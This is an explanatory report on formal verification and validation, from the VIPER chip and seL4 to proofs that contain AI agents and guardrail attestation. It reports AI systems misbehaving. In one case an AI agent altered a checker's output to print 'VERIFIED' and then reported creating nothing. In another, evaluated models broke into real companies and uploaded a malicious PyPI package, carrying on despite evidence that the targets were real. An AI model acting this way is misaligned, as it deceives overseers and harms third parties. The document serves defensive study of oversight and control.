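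Fetzer replied that two of the field's founders, Hoare and Dijkstra, had indeed written as though proof brought certainty. Compilers and operating systems also run on physical machines, so proofs about them only postpone the problem. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive. He also denied having called verification useless. He objected to people pursuing it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

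Ladkin (2019), in a mailing-list post headed *Fetzer*, gives a counterexample to the bolder claim that verifying a program is impossible. Verification compares a program with a specification, and the specification might be something that is always true, such as that the program either stops or does not stop. A one-step proof then shows that any real program, on any hardware, meets it. This refutes the claim of impossibility but not Fetzer's warning about performance, because such a guarantee has no practical value. It also shows that "verified" means little to someone who has not read the specification.

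The part of Fetzer's argument that survived is that no proof, on its own, guarantees what a physical machine will do. His critics never really denied this, and complained that he had ignored the papers in which they described those limits themselves. But proofs can still tell us something about running programs. Engineers calculate the loads on a bridge from equations about idealised steel, and the results are useful because people have measured how closely real steel behaves like the ideal. Similarly, a proof applies to a running program to the extent that its assumptions about the machine hold, and people can test those assumptions.

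### VIPER

During this argument, a British microprocessor called VIPER was being sold as a proven design. Three researchers at a Ministry of Defence laboratory had developed it for uses such as aircraft and nuclear plants, where a fault could kill people. They described the design at four levels, from an abstract specification down to the logic gates, and intended to link the levels by proof. The laboratory contracted the University of Cambridge to work on the higher levels, and Cohn did the proofs there.

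Cohn quotes two pieces of promotional material. One advertised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". According to the other, the gate-level design "has been proven to conform" to the specification. Her own account, together with the history that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie gives in *Knowing Machines*, shows what lay behind those words in 1989:

| Level of description | What it describes | Evidence for it |
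|---|---|---|
| A. Top-level specification | The effect of each instruction | None possible by proof alone, since it states the designers' intention |
| B. Major-state machine | The sequence of steps within each instruction | Complete machine-checked proof that it matches level A |
| C. Block model | The main components and how they connect | Partial proof, with the final comparison to level A not done |
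| D. Logic gates | The design used to make the chips | Simulation and case-by-case checking, with no formal proof |

Even the completed proof did not show that VIPER's arithmetic was correct. Levels A and B used the same symbol for the arithmetic unit, and the proof did not depend on what that unit computed, so it would have succeeded even if the unit added numbers wrongly. The top-level specification also left out what happens when an operator resets the chip or when the chip times out after a memory failure, so no proof against that specification could establish that VIPER handled these events properly.

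The work was still enormous. MacKenzie reports that one of the designers needed three weeks to prove the link between A and B with pencil and paper. The machine-checked version took one person six months and required more than a million inference steps. Cohn's partial proof for level C required more than seven million steps.

Cohn found minor errors in the descriptions at levels A and B, but the chips did not have them. The manufacturers had apparently worked from different documents, and the chips were already in production when she began. The proof was so loosely connected to the product that it could just as easily have missed an error that the chips did have. At level C, the designers had supplied part of the description as a diagram, which Cohn had to translate into logic. She swapped the names of two lines, derived plausible results from the faulty version, and noticed the mistake only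 later, during an unsystematic inspection.

NASA commissioned a review from Computational Logic, a Texas company that was developing a verified processor of its own. The company's reviewers, Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, accepted only one proof as formal, the one linking A and B. They concluded that VIPER had been "intensively simulated and informally checked" but not formally verified. John Cullyer, who had led the VIPER team, repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of their draft.

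By then Charter Technologies, a small English firm, had bought licences to sell VIPER tools, and sales were poor. In July 1990 Randell circulated a news report that an Australian customer, which was using VIPER to control railway crossings, had threatened legal action over alleged misrepresentation. Charter sued the ministry in the High Court in January 1991, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation, which the ministry vigorously contested. Charter went into liquidation before the case could be heard, so no judge ever ruled on whether VIPER had a proof. Hansard, the record of the British parliament, shows that an MP asked about letters from Charter's liquidators that June.

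According to MacKenzie, nobody had found a bug in the chips, and VIPER had received more scrutiny than any comparable design. It sold badly because it was slow and customers were reluctant to give up processors they knew. The episode is therefore poor evidence that verification produces bad hardware. But the advertisers used one word for a complete formal proof, a partial one and a large amount of careful simulation, and their customers had no way to tell which they were buying. The advertisers could accurately have said that the instruction specification matched a more detailed model of the control steps, with arithmetic, resets and time-outs excluded.

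### The record of verified software

In 1979 De Millo and colleagues could say that nobody had verified a working system. Thirty years later, *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2009) presented a computer-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of C code matched an abstract specification. The code was for a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory and decides what each program may access.

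They also said they had assumed that the compiler, some hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware all worked correctly. Such assumptions identify the trusted base, meaning everything the proof does not cover that must still work for the proof to hold of the running system. Later work on seL4 shrank the trusted base by using formal methods to compare the compiled machine code with the C code, so for some processors users no longer have to trust the compiler. The hardware stays in the trusted base, as Fetzer would have expected.

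The seL4 project also provides some of the evidence that was missing in 1979. Ordinary testing and use had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the main verification work began, and verification then uncovered another 144. This is not a fair comparison of the two methods, because the team put far more effort into the proof than into testing, but it does show that proving can find many errors in code that people have already used.

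A better comparison came from compilers. CompCert is a C compiler whose central stages have been proved to preserve the meaning of the program they translate. Yang and colleagues (2011) wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. If two compiled versions of the same program give different answers, at least one compiler is wrong. A reader replying to Lipton's 2019 post pointed out that Csmith found errors in every compiler the team tried, but in about six years of processor time it found none in the verified part of CompCert.

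The bugs that Yang and colleagues did find in CompCert were outside that part. Some were in the early stages that read the source code, which the proof did not cover at the time. Another came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the compiler could produce an instruction that was valid under the description but impossible on the real chip. Cohn had warned about this kind of gap between a model and a device.

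In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) looked for such gaps in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that coordinate several computers over a network. Through code review and testing, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network, the file system and other unverified software. Three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols.

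One of the tool bugs supports the doubts of De Millo and colleagues. If the proving program crashed, the software that ran it could report success. Fonseca and colleagues then built a testing kit for the assumptions and the connecting code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Anyone who has a proof can likewise use it to see where testing is still needed.

These three cases are a small sample of unusually careful projects, so we can't use them to estimate a defect rate for verified software in general. But the failures occurred in the same places in all three, which is useful to anyone reading a claim about a policy engine. A proof makes bugs in the verified code much less likely, so a sceptical customer should ask first about everything connected to that code.

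### What is settled, and what people still dispute

De Millo and colleagues were wrong to claim that people must read a program proof before anyone can rely on it. CompCert's users don't read its proof, and random testing has given them good reason to trust the part of the compiler that the proof covers. De Millo and colleagues were right about specifications, and their most capable opponents agreed with them at the time. Nobody now seriously defends the idea that a proof about a model guarantees a machine's behaviour without further assumptions.

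The meaning of "proved" is less settled. Some people reserve the word for a complete formal derivation. Others reply, as MacKenzie notes, that most of mathematics would fail that standard. A company can avoid this dispute by following Cohn's advice never to call a system verified without stating how detailed the models are, which features they leave out and what is assumed about normal operation. Readers can then assess the claim whichever word the company uses.

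People also disagree about how much proofs contribute to safety overall. Cohn guessed that the correctness of an abstract design was "a relatively minor contribution" to the reliability of real systems, compared with staff training, communication and mechanical parts. Hoare, a founder of the field, partly retracted his early hopes in 1995. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, he wrote that the world did not suffer much from the problems his research had set out to solve. Both judgements predate seL4 and CompCert, and neither concerned software under deliberate attack. Proofs that cover all inputs are worth more against an attacker, who will search for the one input that nobody tested.

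Another worry is that a proof makes people careless. Designers who believe a system cannot fail remove the protections that would have limited the damage when it does, which De Millo and colleagues called the Titanic effect. They quoted the designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, who had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because verified programs should not have any. How often this happens is an open question, but a company with a verified policy engine might decide that it no longer needs the sandbox, even though the sandbox limits the damage when the engine's rules are wrong.

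Whether the objection about constant change holds has turned out to depend on what is changing. CompCert and seL4 have fairly stable specifications, which makes years of proof work worthwhile. The example company's rule file is on version 17 and will change again, perhaps next week. The engine that applies the rules can have a much more stable specification, for instance that it never allows an action that a current rule forbids. Because a proof of that property wouldn't depend on what the rules say, it could remain valid through every edit to the rule file, but it wouldn't show that any edit was wise.

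## What can be proved about an agent's safeguards

Nobody knows how to write a useful mathematical specification of everything a language model should do, let alone prove that a model meets it. The software around the model is ordinary code, so engineers can prove things about it with the methods used for seL4 and CompCert. But this code takes its instructions from the model, so a proof about the code is most useful if it holds no matter what the model proposes.

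In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) constructed such a proof for PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. To their knowledge, it is the first for any agent framework.

### The containment theorem

The construction has five steps:

1. Moon and Varshney fix a list of the kinds of action the framework accepts, four in this case. The model's text has to become an action of one of these kinds before it can have any effect.
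2. They replace the model with a procedure that has no body. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, then has to allow for the procedure returning any action on the list.
3. They write an abstract model, a small state machine that turns each action into an event, such as "read this file", or "no effect" if it refuses. The policy allows reads only inside a workspace folder, calls only to listed tools, and steps only up to a fixed limit. Dafny checks that the abstract model obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions.
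4. They write a more detailed model of the framework's main loop and prove that each step it can take matches a step of the abstract model. This relation is called refinement.
5. Dafny compiles the verified code into Python, which runs the agent.

The proof covers every sequence of actions, so it holds whether the model is careful, has been hijacked or has goals of its own.

To state the theorem, let s be the state before a step, a the action, e the resulting event and s′ the state afterwards. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is a condition that holds for acceptable steps. Let M be the abstract model with policy Πᴍ, and I the detailed model with policy Πɪ. The theorem has two assumptions:

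- **Abstract safety.** For every sequence of actions, every step of M satisfies Πᴍ.
- **Refinement.** M and I start in matching states. Whenever their states match and I can take a step, M can take a step with the same action, a matching event and a matching final state. If M's step satisfies Πᴍ, then I's step satisfies Πɪ.

The conclusion is that every step of I satisfies Πɪ, whatever chooses the actions.

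The proof is by induction on the steps of any run of I. The starting states match, so M can copy the first step. The two are then in matching states again, so M can copy the second step, and so on. This gives a run of M with the same actions. Every step of that run satisfies Πᴍ by the first assumption, so every step of the original run satisfies Πɪ by the second.

Suppose a hijacked language model issues a request to read a password file outside the workspace. The detailed and abstract models both block the request and emit "no effect", and the policy holds. If a programmer had left the check out of one branch of the detailed model, that model could emit "read the password file". The abstract model has no matching step, so Dafny would reject the refinement proof.

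### From the theorem to a running agent

The theorem is about two state machines. To apply it to a deployed agent, Moon and Varshney assume that every outside effect passes through the list of actions and appears in the model as an event. This assumption is known as complete mediation, and they call it effect exclusivity. If the agent's process can also open a network connection directly, data can leave through that connection even though the theorem remains true. OpenAI's package service would have broken the assumption in the same way.

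An effect can also differ from its event even when it passes through the interface. For example, a file inside the workspace may be a link to a password file elsewhere. If the framework checks only the file's name, the event is a permitted read, even though the effect is to read the password file, which is forbidden.

The trusted base consists of:

- the policy itself
- the rules that match states and events in one model with those in the other
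- effect exclusivity
- the code that turns the model's text into actions
- Dafny's verifier and compiler

The guarantee also depends on the Python runtime, operating system and hardware working correctly, but not on the language model, its prompts or its training, which is the method's main attraction. A more capable model may find more ways around the interface, but it cannot make the verified loop emit a forbidden event.

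Moon and Varshney acknowledge that no proof connects the detailed model to the running Python, and that the model leaves out timing and concurrency (several things happening at once). They tested the compiled program on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. Their guarantee covers code compiled from Dafny, not PocketFlow's original Python.

Moon and Varshney call the guarantee "universal" and rank it above the "empirical" assurance that a sandbox provides. That ranking is a little misleading, because the proof covers every action on a list, while a sandbox can also limit effects that bypass the list. They recommend using both.

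### Which properties fit

The method works for any property that engineers can state in terms of the action, its arguments, the resulting event and the system's state. Moon and Varshney's examples include unauthorised network traffic and destructive file operations. They exclude truthfulness and manipulation, which depend on what the model's words mean. Applied to a coding agent, their criterion gives results like these:

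| Property | Does it fit? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes nothing outside the project folder | Yes | The location is an argument of the action |
| The agent spends at most $500 a month | Yes | The state can include a running total |
| A person approves every database deletion | Yes, if the state records approvals | The proof covers the recorded approval, but not whether the person read the request |
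| The agent's progress reports are true | No | Truth depends on the meaning of the text |
| The code it writes contains no backdoor | No | Writing the file is a permitted action, whatever the file contains |
| The user would have wanted this action | No | The user's intent is not part of the state |

Even a property that fits may be of little use if the actions are too broad. Moon and Varshney warn that if a framework offers a general command line, the guarantee reduces to a guarantee about that one action. The example company's agent has this problem, because a proof about which commands it starts would not cover the file changes a permitted script makes.

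The company could replace the command line with narrow actions such as "run the tests" and "delete old build files". That would strengthen the guarantee, but the agent could do less, and programmers might well switch to a competitor's agent. If the company keeps the command line, it has to rely on the sandbox for everything that happens inside a command. PocketFlow has only four kinds of action, and Moon and Varshney leave open whether the method scales to frameworks with dozens.

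### Proofs that succeed on an empty specification

The statement "every file the agent has read is inside the workspace" is vacuously true if the agent's list of read files is always empty, because there are no entries to check. If the software never adds files to the list, a verifier will accept the statement even when the agent reads files outside the workspace.

Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications and proofs, which created a risk that a model would look at the code and write a specification that merely described it. To reduce this risk, their main procedure hid the code from the model that wrote the safety property. They also required every result to be valid Dafny, and its proof to fail both when they removed the proof's main content and when they inserted a plausible error.

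Moon and Varshney tried the procedure on two agents, with and without giving the model access to the code. One agent searched documents, and its data did not fit the template for safety properties. The model that could see the code detected the mismatch and left the relevant field blank. The safety condition then applied to an empty field, so it did not constrain the behaviour it was supposed to cover. All three checks still passed, and Dafny accepted the proof. Moon and Varshney propose a fourth check, that every field in a safety condition can be non-empty in some state the program can reach.

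The problem is common elsewhere. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) reproduced an existing method in which a language model solves programming problems in Dafny. On one set of problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 solutions, but 94.7% of the accepted solutions had no exit assertion, so Dafny had not checked that they gave the right answer. Only 1.9% of the accepted solutions had an exit assertion that referred to a definition in a separate specification. An assertion without such a reference can still be meaningful, so 1.9% is not the share of worthwhile proofs.

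An exit assertion can also be too weak, like the one a sorting program could meet by filling its list with zeros. Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every solution to refer to a specification, yet between 11% and 15% of its verified solutions failed hidden tests.

### Verified checkers with room for a backdoor

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) tried to make the specification the only thing that had to be trusted. Security tools often use a program called a solver to check whether any input could violate a policy. If the solver finds such an input, anyone can inspect it. If it reports that none exists, there is nothing to inspect, and solvers have bugs. Philipp therefore required a step-by-step certificate for each negative result and had AI agents write programs to check the certificates and prove those programs correct. No person reviewed the code or the proofs, but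 a person did review the specifications.

The checkers rejected every false certificate in Philipp's tests. Along the way, he found errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers.

The theorem for one checker is that if the checker accepts a certificate, the solver's negative answer is correct. Philipp points out that a checker could satisfy this theorem and still contain a backdoor. It could reject valid certificates whenever a secret trigger appears, because the theorem puts no condition on rejection. It could also copy its input to an outsider, because the theorem does not cover other outputs. Philipp inferred these possibilities from the theorem's wording and did not build either backdoor.

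A third problem actually occurred when an AI agent instructed to attack the system changed the code that prints the verdict, which the proof didn't cover. Setting a particular variable then made the checker print "VERIFIED" for a certificate it had rejected. The modified program still passed verification and its tests. In its final report, the agent said it had created nothing.

The same gaps could affect the example company's policy engine. The specification suggested earlier requires only that the engine never allow an action a current rule forbids. An engine that blocked everything would meet it, and so would one that sent a copy of every command to a stranger. A better specification states what the engine must do with each action, including the ones it should allow, and rules out any other output.

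Philipp's system stops AI agents from editing a specification after review, but he notes that this can also lock in a wrong specification. One of his specifications needed six independent reviews. Four of them found errors that would have let false results through, although the automatic validator had reported full success every time.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

A customer who uses an agent over the internet has a more basic worry: the company may not be running its advertised safeguards at all. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on this by using a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine.

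The company publishes its guardrail's code and loads it into this environment. The environment computes a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters it. The company then loads its private agent, and the guardrail checks what goes in and out. With each response, the environment can produce a signed document containing fingerprints of the code and of the request and response. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprints.

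Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail code ten times, the signed document 100 times and the response 100 times. The customer's check detected every change. Running in the environment made responses and guardrail checks about 25% to 38% slower. The customer still has to trust the cloud provider that runs the hardware and any outside model the guardrail calls.

The document produced by Jin and colleagues' system shows that a particular guardrail handled a particular response, but not that the guardrail is effective. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they used, caught 54% of unsafe content in their test. A dishonest company could also study the guardrail's published code and craft responses that get past it. Jin and colleagues write that nobody should advertise their system as proof of safety.

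The containment theorem covers all actions in a model of the program, but does not show that anyone is running that program. A customer could reasonably also ask for the signed document, which shows that a program ran but not how it behaves.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification startup. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Such work had previously taken experts years, which made it impractical for most software.

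The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications and proved that no input up to a set size could cause a crash. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian software news site OpenNET. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

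The proofs have several limits:

- They cover 239 test entry points, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. A program that calls the same library in a different way may be outside them.
- They apply to inputs under 64 megabytes.
- They concern code compiled for RISC-V processors, in a mathematical model of the processor and the Linux operating system.
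- They leave out multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code when a program starts) and hardware faults.
- They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions. A library that never crashes can still return a wrong answer.

Calling the 123 libraries "verified" would leave all of this out. The result is still impressive, because attackers commonly use memory errors to take over a program. Proofs about compiled code also don't depend on the compiler being correct. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for x86, the type of processor in most servers, covering the behaviour of a whole program.

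For the example company, such a proof would mean that a malformed command could not crash the policy engine, but the same could be proved of an engine that allowed every action.

### What cheaper proofs change

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that language models suit proof writing unusually well because a small checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. He expected lower costs to extend verification to far more software. That had largely happened within a year. Each of Moon and Varshney's runs used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), and Dafny checked each path through the program in at most 2.5 seconds.

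The old objection that software changes too quickly for proofs to keep up is weaker when proofs take little work to produce. The example company could redo the proofs about its policy engine for every release. It could also prove facts about each version of the rule file, for instance that no combination of rules lets the agent delete the shared database without approval.

Somebody still has to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus write in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells help with these, but the other evidence supports their claim. In Philipp's project, agents wrote about 132,000 lines of proofs and code, and people had to review about 5,000 lines of specifications. That is far less to review, but it requires careful reading, and when proofs are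 easy to produce, it is also easy to produce specifications faster than anyone can read them.

A dispute from February 2026 shows how a specification can go wrong even among experts. Symbolic Software (2026) alleged that since August 2024 a specification published by Cryspen, a company that makes verified cryptography, had computed something different from the official standard it was meant to follow. It also alleged that the tools had been set to accept the relevant proof without checking it, while a status page listed the component as verified. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan (2026), wrote that the company had always explained its assumptions and limits to customers, that he had learned to resist simplifying such claims for a wider audience, and that Cryspen had begun to revise its documentation.

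Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified". The same ambiguity confused VIPER's customers in 1989, and it can now cause confusion about far more proofs.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hoped that proofs could do much more than secure a policy engine. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues proposed building AI systems with a guarantee about their effects on the world. The guarantee would need three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee could be a limit on the probability of harm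 rather than a promise that harm is impossible.

The argument for using proofs is that tests cover only a limited number of situations, and a very capable system may meet new ones or behave differently when it knows that people are watching. A proof covers every situation the world model describes. People can also check it without trusting whoever produced it, so an untrusted AI could do much of the work of writing it.

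Andrew Dickson replied later that year in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Like Fetzer, he argued that a proof about the physical world is only as reliable as the model it is based on. For the threats that worry people most, such as an engineered virus, nobody has a model of biology that is close to accurate enough, and nobody could measure the starting conditions it would need. He also doubted that AI would supply such models in time to help.

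The events of 2026 support each side on a different part of the question. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, as Dalrymple and colleagues hoped. Moon and Varshney's work also follows the structure they proposed, with a state machine as the world model, a policy as the specification and Dafny as the verifier. But its world model extends only as far as the agent's interface. None of the proofs described above models anything more complicated than a computer, so Dickson's objection about the physical world still stands.

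The remaining disagreement is about how much harm people can prevent at that interface. Suppose an agent can order DNA from a laboratory. A proof can establish that it orders only from approved suppliers and only after a biologist has signed the request, but the biologist still has to judge whether the sequence is dangerous. Such a proof may be enough for an agent with a few narrow actions. It is much less reassuring for one that writes software or advice for people to use, because the text itself can be harmful.

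### A claim for the policy engine

With its assumptions written out, the example company's claim that "the policy engine is formally verified" might become:

> For release 4.2 of our coding agent, a computer has checked a proof that, for every action the language model could propose, the policy engine gives the result the loaded rule file prescribes (block, allow, or send to the judging model) and produces no other output except its log. The proof covers reading, writing or deleting a file, making a network request, and starting a command. It does not cover what a command does after it starts. For that we rely on the sandbox, which we have tested but not proved correct. The proof assumes that every outside effect of the agent passes through the engine, apart from the effects of running commands, and that our software correctly converts the model's text into an action and finds the real location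 of each file. It also assumes that the engine handles one action at a time, that nothing changes a file between the check and the action, and that the agent cannot alter the engine, the rule file or the log. Finally, it assumes that the verifier, compiler, operating system and hardware work correctly. Two engineers who did not write the specification have reviewed it, and we confirmed that each rule in file 17 is triggered by at least one action. We have not proved that the rules forbid everything they should.

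The claim doesn't include a miss rate because the proof doesn't provide one. If the rules forbid 30 of the 100 harmful actions that the agent proposes each month, the engine will block those 30, provided the assumptions hold, but the proof doesn't cover the other 70.

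## Validation: whether the requirement was the right one

Whether the example company's rules should forbid more depends on what people use the agent for and what could go wrong in those uses. Engineers call the attempt to answer this question validation.

### Boehm's two questions

In *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984), the software engineer Barry Boehm wrote that verification answers the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation answers "Am I building the right product?" An engineer answers the first question by comparing the product with its specification. Answering the second requires comparing the product with the job it is for, which no document describes in full.

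Standards bodies have not followed Boehm consistently. ISO 9000, the quality management vocabulary, defines verification as confirming that something fulfils specified requirements, and validation as confirming that it fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. But the IEEE's 1990 glossary defined validation as checking whether a system "satisfies specified requirements", which is almost exactly ISO's definition of verification. The 2016 edition of IEEE 1012 keeps that definition and adds a second, under which validation shows that a system solves the right problem and meets its users' needs. The international vocabulary of measurement defines validation as verification in which the requirements are adequate for the intended use.

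A company can therefore choose a definition of "validated" that means only that the product passed tests against the company's own specification. When OpenAI wrote that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox its agents later escaped from, readers could not tell which definition it meant.

*Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (Zave and Jackson, 1997) describes more exactly what to check. Let R be the requirement, a statement about the world that people want to be true. Let S be the machine's specification, and let K be the designers' assumptions about the machine's surroundings. The design works if S and K together imply R. Verification shows that the machine satisfies S. Validation has to show that K is true and that R is what people need. K can be false, or R can be the wrong requirement, even when every proof about S is correct.

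### Certificates

"Validated" has a narrower meaning in US government purchasing. FIPS 140 is the American standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. An accredited laboratory tests a module against it, then the US standards agency, NIST, and its Canadian counterpart issue a validation certificate for a named version. Federal agencies must treat data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted. Boehm would have called the laboratory's work verification, because the laboratory tests against the standard's requirements without asking whether they suit a particular buyer.

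Buyers can easily expect more from a certificate than it covers. In January 2010 the German security firm SySS showed that it could open several models of encrypted USB drive without the password, although the drives had FIPS 140-2 certificates. A program on the user's computer checked the password and then sent the drive the same unlocking message every time. SySS wrote a program that sent the message without checking the password. NIST initially thought the fault lay in the software on the computer and not in the module it had certified. That was probably true, but the data on a lost drive was still exposed.

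Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security, makes the choice of requirements more visible. A vendor can choose a protection profile, a published list of the threats a type of product should resist and the functions it needs. Evaluators then check the product against the profile, at a level of thoroughness from 1 to 7. Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in October 2002.

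Jonathan Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2003) examined the security evaluation of Windows 2000. The requirements profile Microsoft had chosen assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and covered only accidental or casual attempts to break in. It expressly excluded determined attackers, so it did not fit a computer connected to the internet. Shapiro concluded that buyers could be fairly confident that Windows 2000 met "an inadequate set of requirements". The evaluation level measured how thoroughly the evaluators had checked Windows against those requirements, so a higher level would only have given more confidence that it met them.

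In the scheme's defence, Shapiro could make this criticism only because the profile was public. A company that announces "validated safeguards" for an AI agent without publishing the threats it considered gives its critics less information than Microsoft did.

### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew had received a warning of wind shear, so they approached faster than usual. They also kept the right wing slightly low to counter a crosswind, but by then the wind was mostly behind them.

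An A320 slows down with wheel brakes, thrust reversers on the engines, and ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that press the wheels onto the runway by reducing lift. Deploying reversers or ground spoilers in the air can be fatal. In 1991 a reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in flight, and all 223 people on board died. To prevent this kind of accident, the A320's designers locked both devices until sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The spoilers required either enough weight on both main landing-gear legs or wheels turning faster than 72 knots, and the reversers required weight on both legs.

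At Warsaw the right wheels touched down 770 metres along the runway, and the left wheels followed about nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then the left landing gear carried no weight, and the wheels were not turning fast enough on the flooded surface to meet the other condition, so the spoilers and reversers stayed locked, as specified. The wheel brakes took about four seconds longer to work. The aircraft ran off the end of the 2,800-metre runway and hit an embankment, killing two of the 70 people on board.

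The Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions, but added that the aircraft's design had limited the crew's use of the brakes. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the software satisfied its specification, S, but K, the assumptions about the world, was false because the designers had assumed that an aircraft on the runway always has weight on both legs or fast-turning wheels. The missing requirement was that the crew must be able to slow the aircraft once it is on the runway, even if it lands on one side first on a wet surface.

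The example company could easily make a similar mistake. Its rules require human approval for changes to a production database, but a rule can depend only on what is in the command. If the rule identifies production databases by names that begin with "prod", then K includes the assumption that everybody follows the naming convention. If someone named a production database "orders-new", a proof of the policy engine would still be valid, but the rule would not trigger human approval for changes to that database.

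### A proof of the Wi-Fi handshake

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh session key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He et al., 2005) proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed how an attacker within radio range could still decrypt traffic.

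The attack uses a feature intended for bad connections:

1. The third message tells the phone to install the session key. The phone installs it, sets its packet counter to the starting value and replies with the fourth message.
2. The attacker blocks the reply, so the access point assumes that the third message got lost and sends it again.
3. The phone installs the same key again and resets the counter.
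4. The phone now encrypts new packets with counter values it has already used.

WPA2 encrypts each packet p by combining it with a stream of bits k that depends on the key and the counter. The encrypted packet is c = p ⊕ k, where ⊕ gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ. If two packets share a key and counter value, k cancels out and c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂, so an attacker who knows or guesses one packet can calculate the other.

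The attack does not contradict the proof, because the attacker never learns the session key and both sides are who they appear to be. Vanhoef and Piessens point out that the proof's model did not include when a device installs the key. R was incomplete because it did not require that a device never reuse a counter value with the same key. Once people knew about this requirement, they could prove that the protocol met it. Cremers and colleagues (2020) modelled key installation and counters in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* and showed that the repaired protocol resists such attacks.

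The handshake had been in use for more than a decade and had received far more expert attention than any company's rule file will. Like a search for hazards, validation can find missing requirements but can't show that none remain.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models were solving capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to find secret information on a simulated network. Their prompts said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew.

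Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI disclosed its own break-in. Six runs were involved:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
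- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The review missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but another misconfiguration prevented the abort command from working. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity.

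Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had believed that everything they encountered was simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and were willing to risk harm to finish a task.

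Its best evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the run in isolation, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its steps. In replays that began just before the model committed to its plan to upload the package, stronger evidence of a real internet raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model carried on at about the same rate. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

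So the test environment relied on two false assumptions: that the network was sealed, and that a model would stop if it was not. A requirement was also missing, because none of the prompts stated which systems the model was allowed to touch. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old sentence only described the environment, so the model had no instruction to follow once the description proved false. Testers must also check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation and confirm that the task has a solution.

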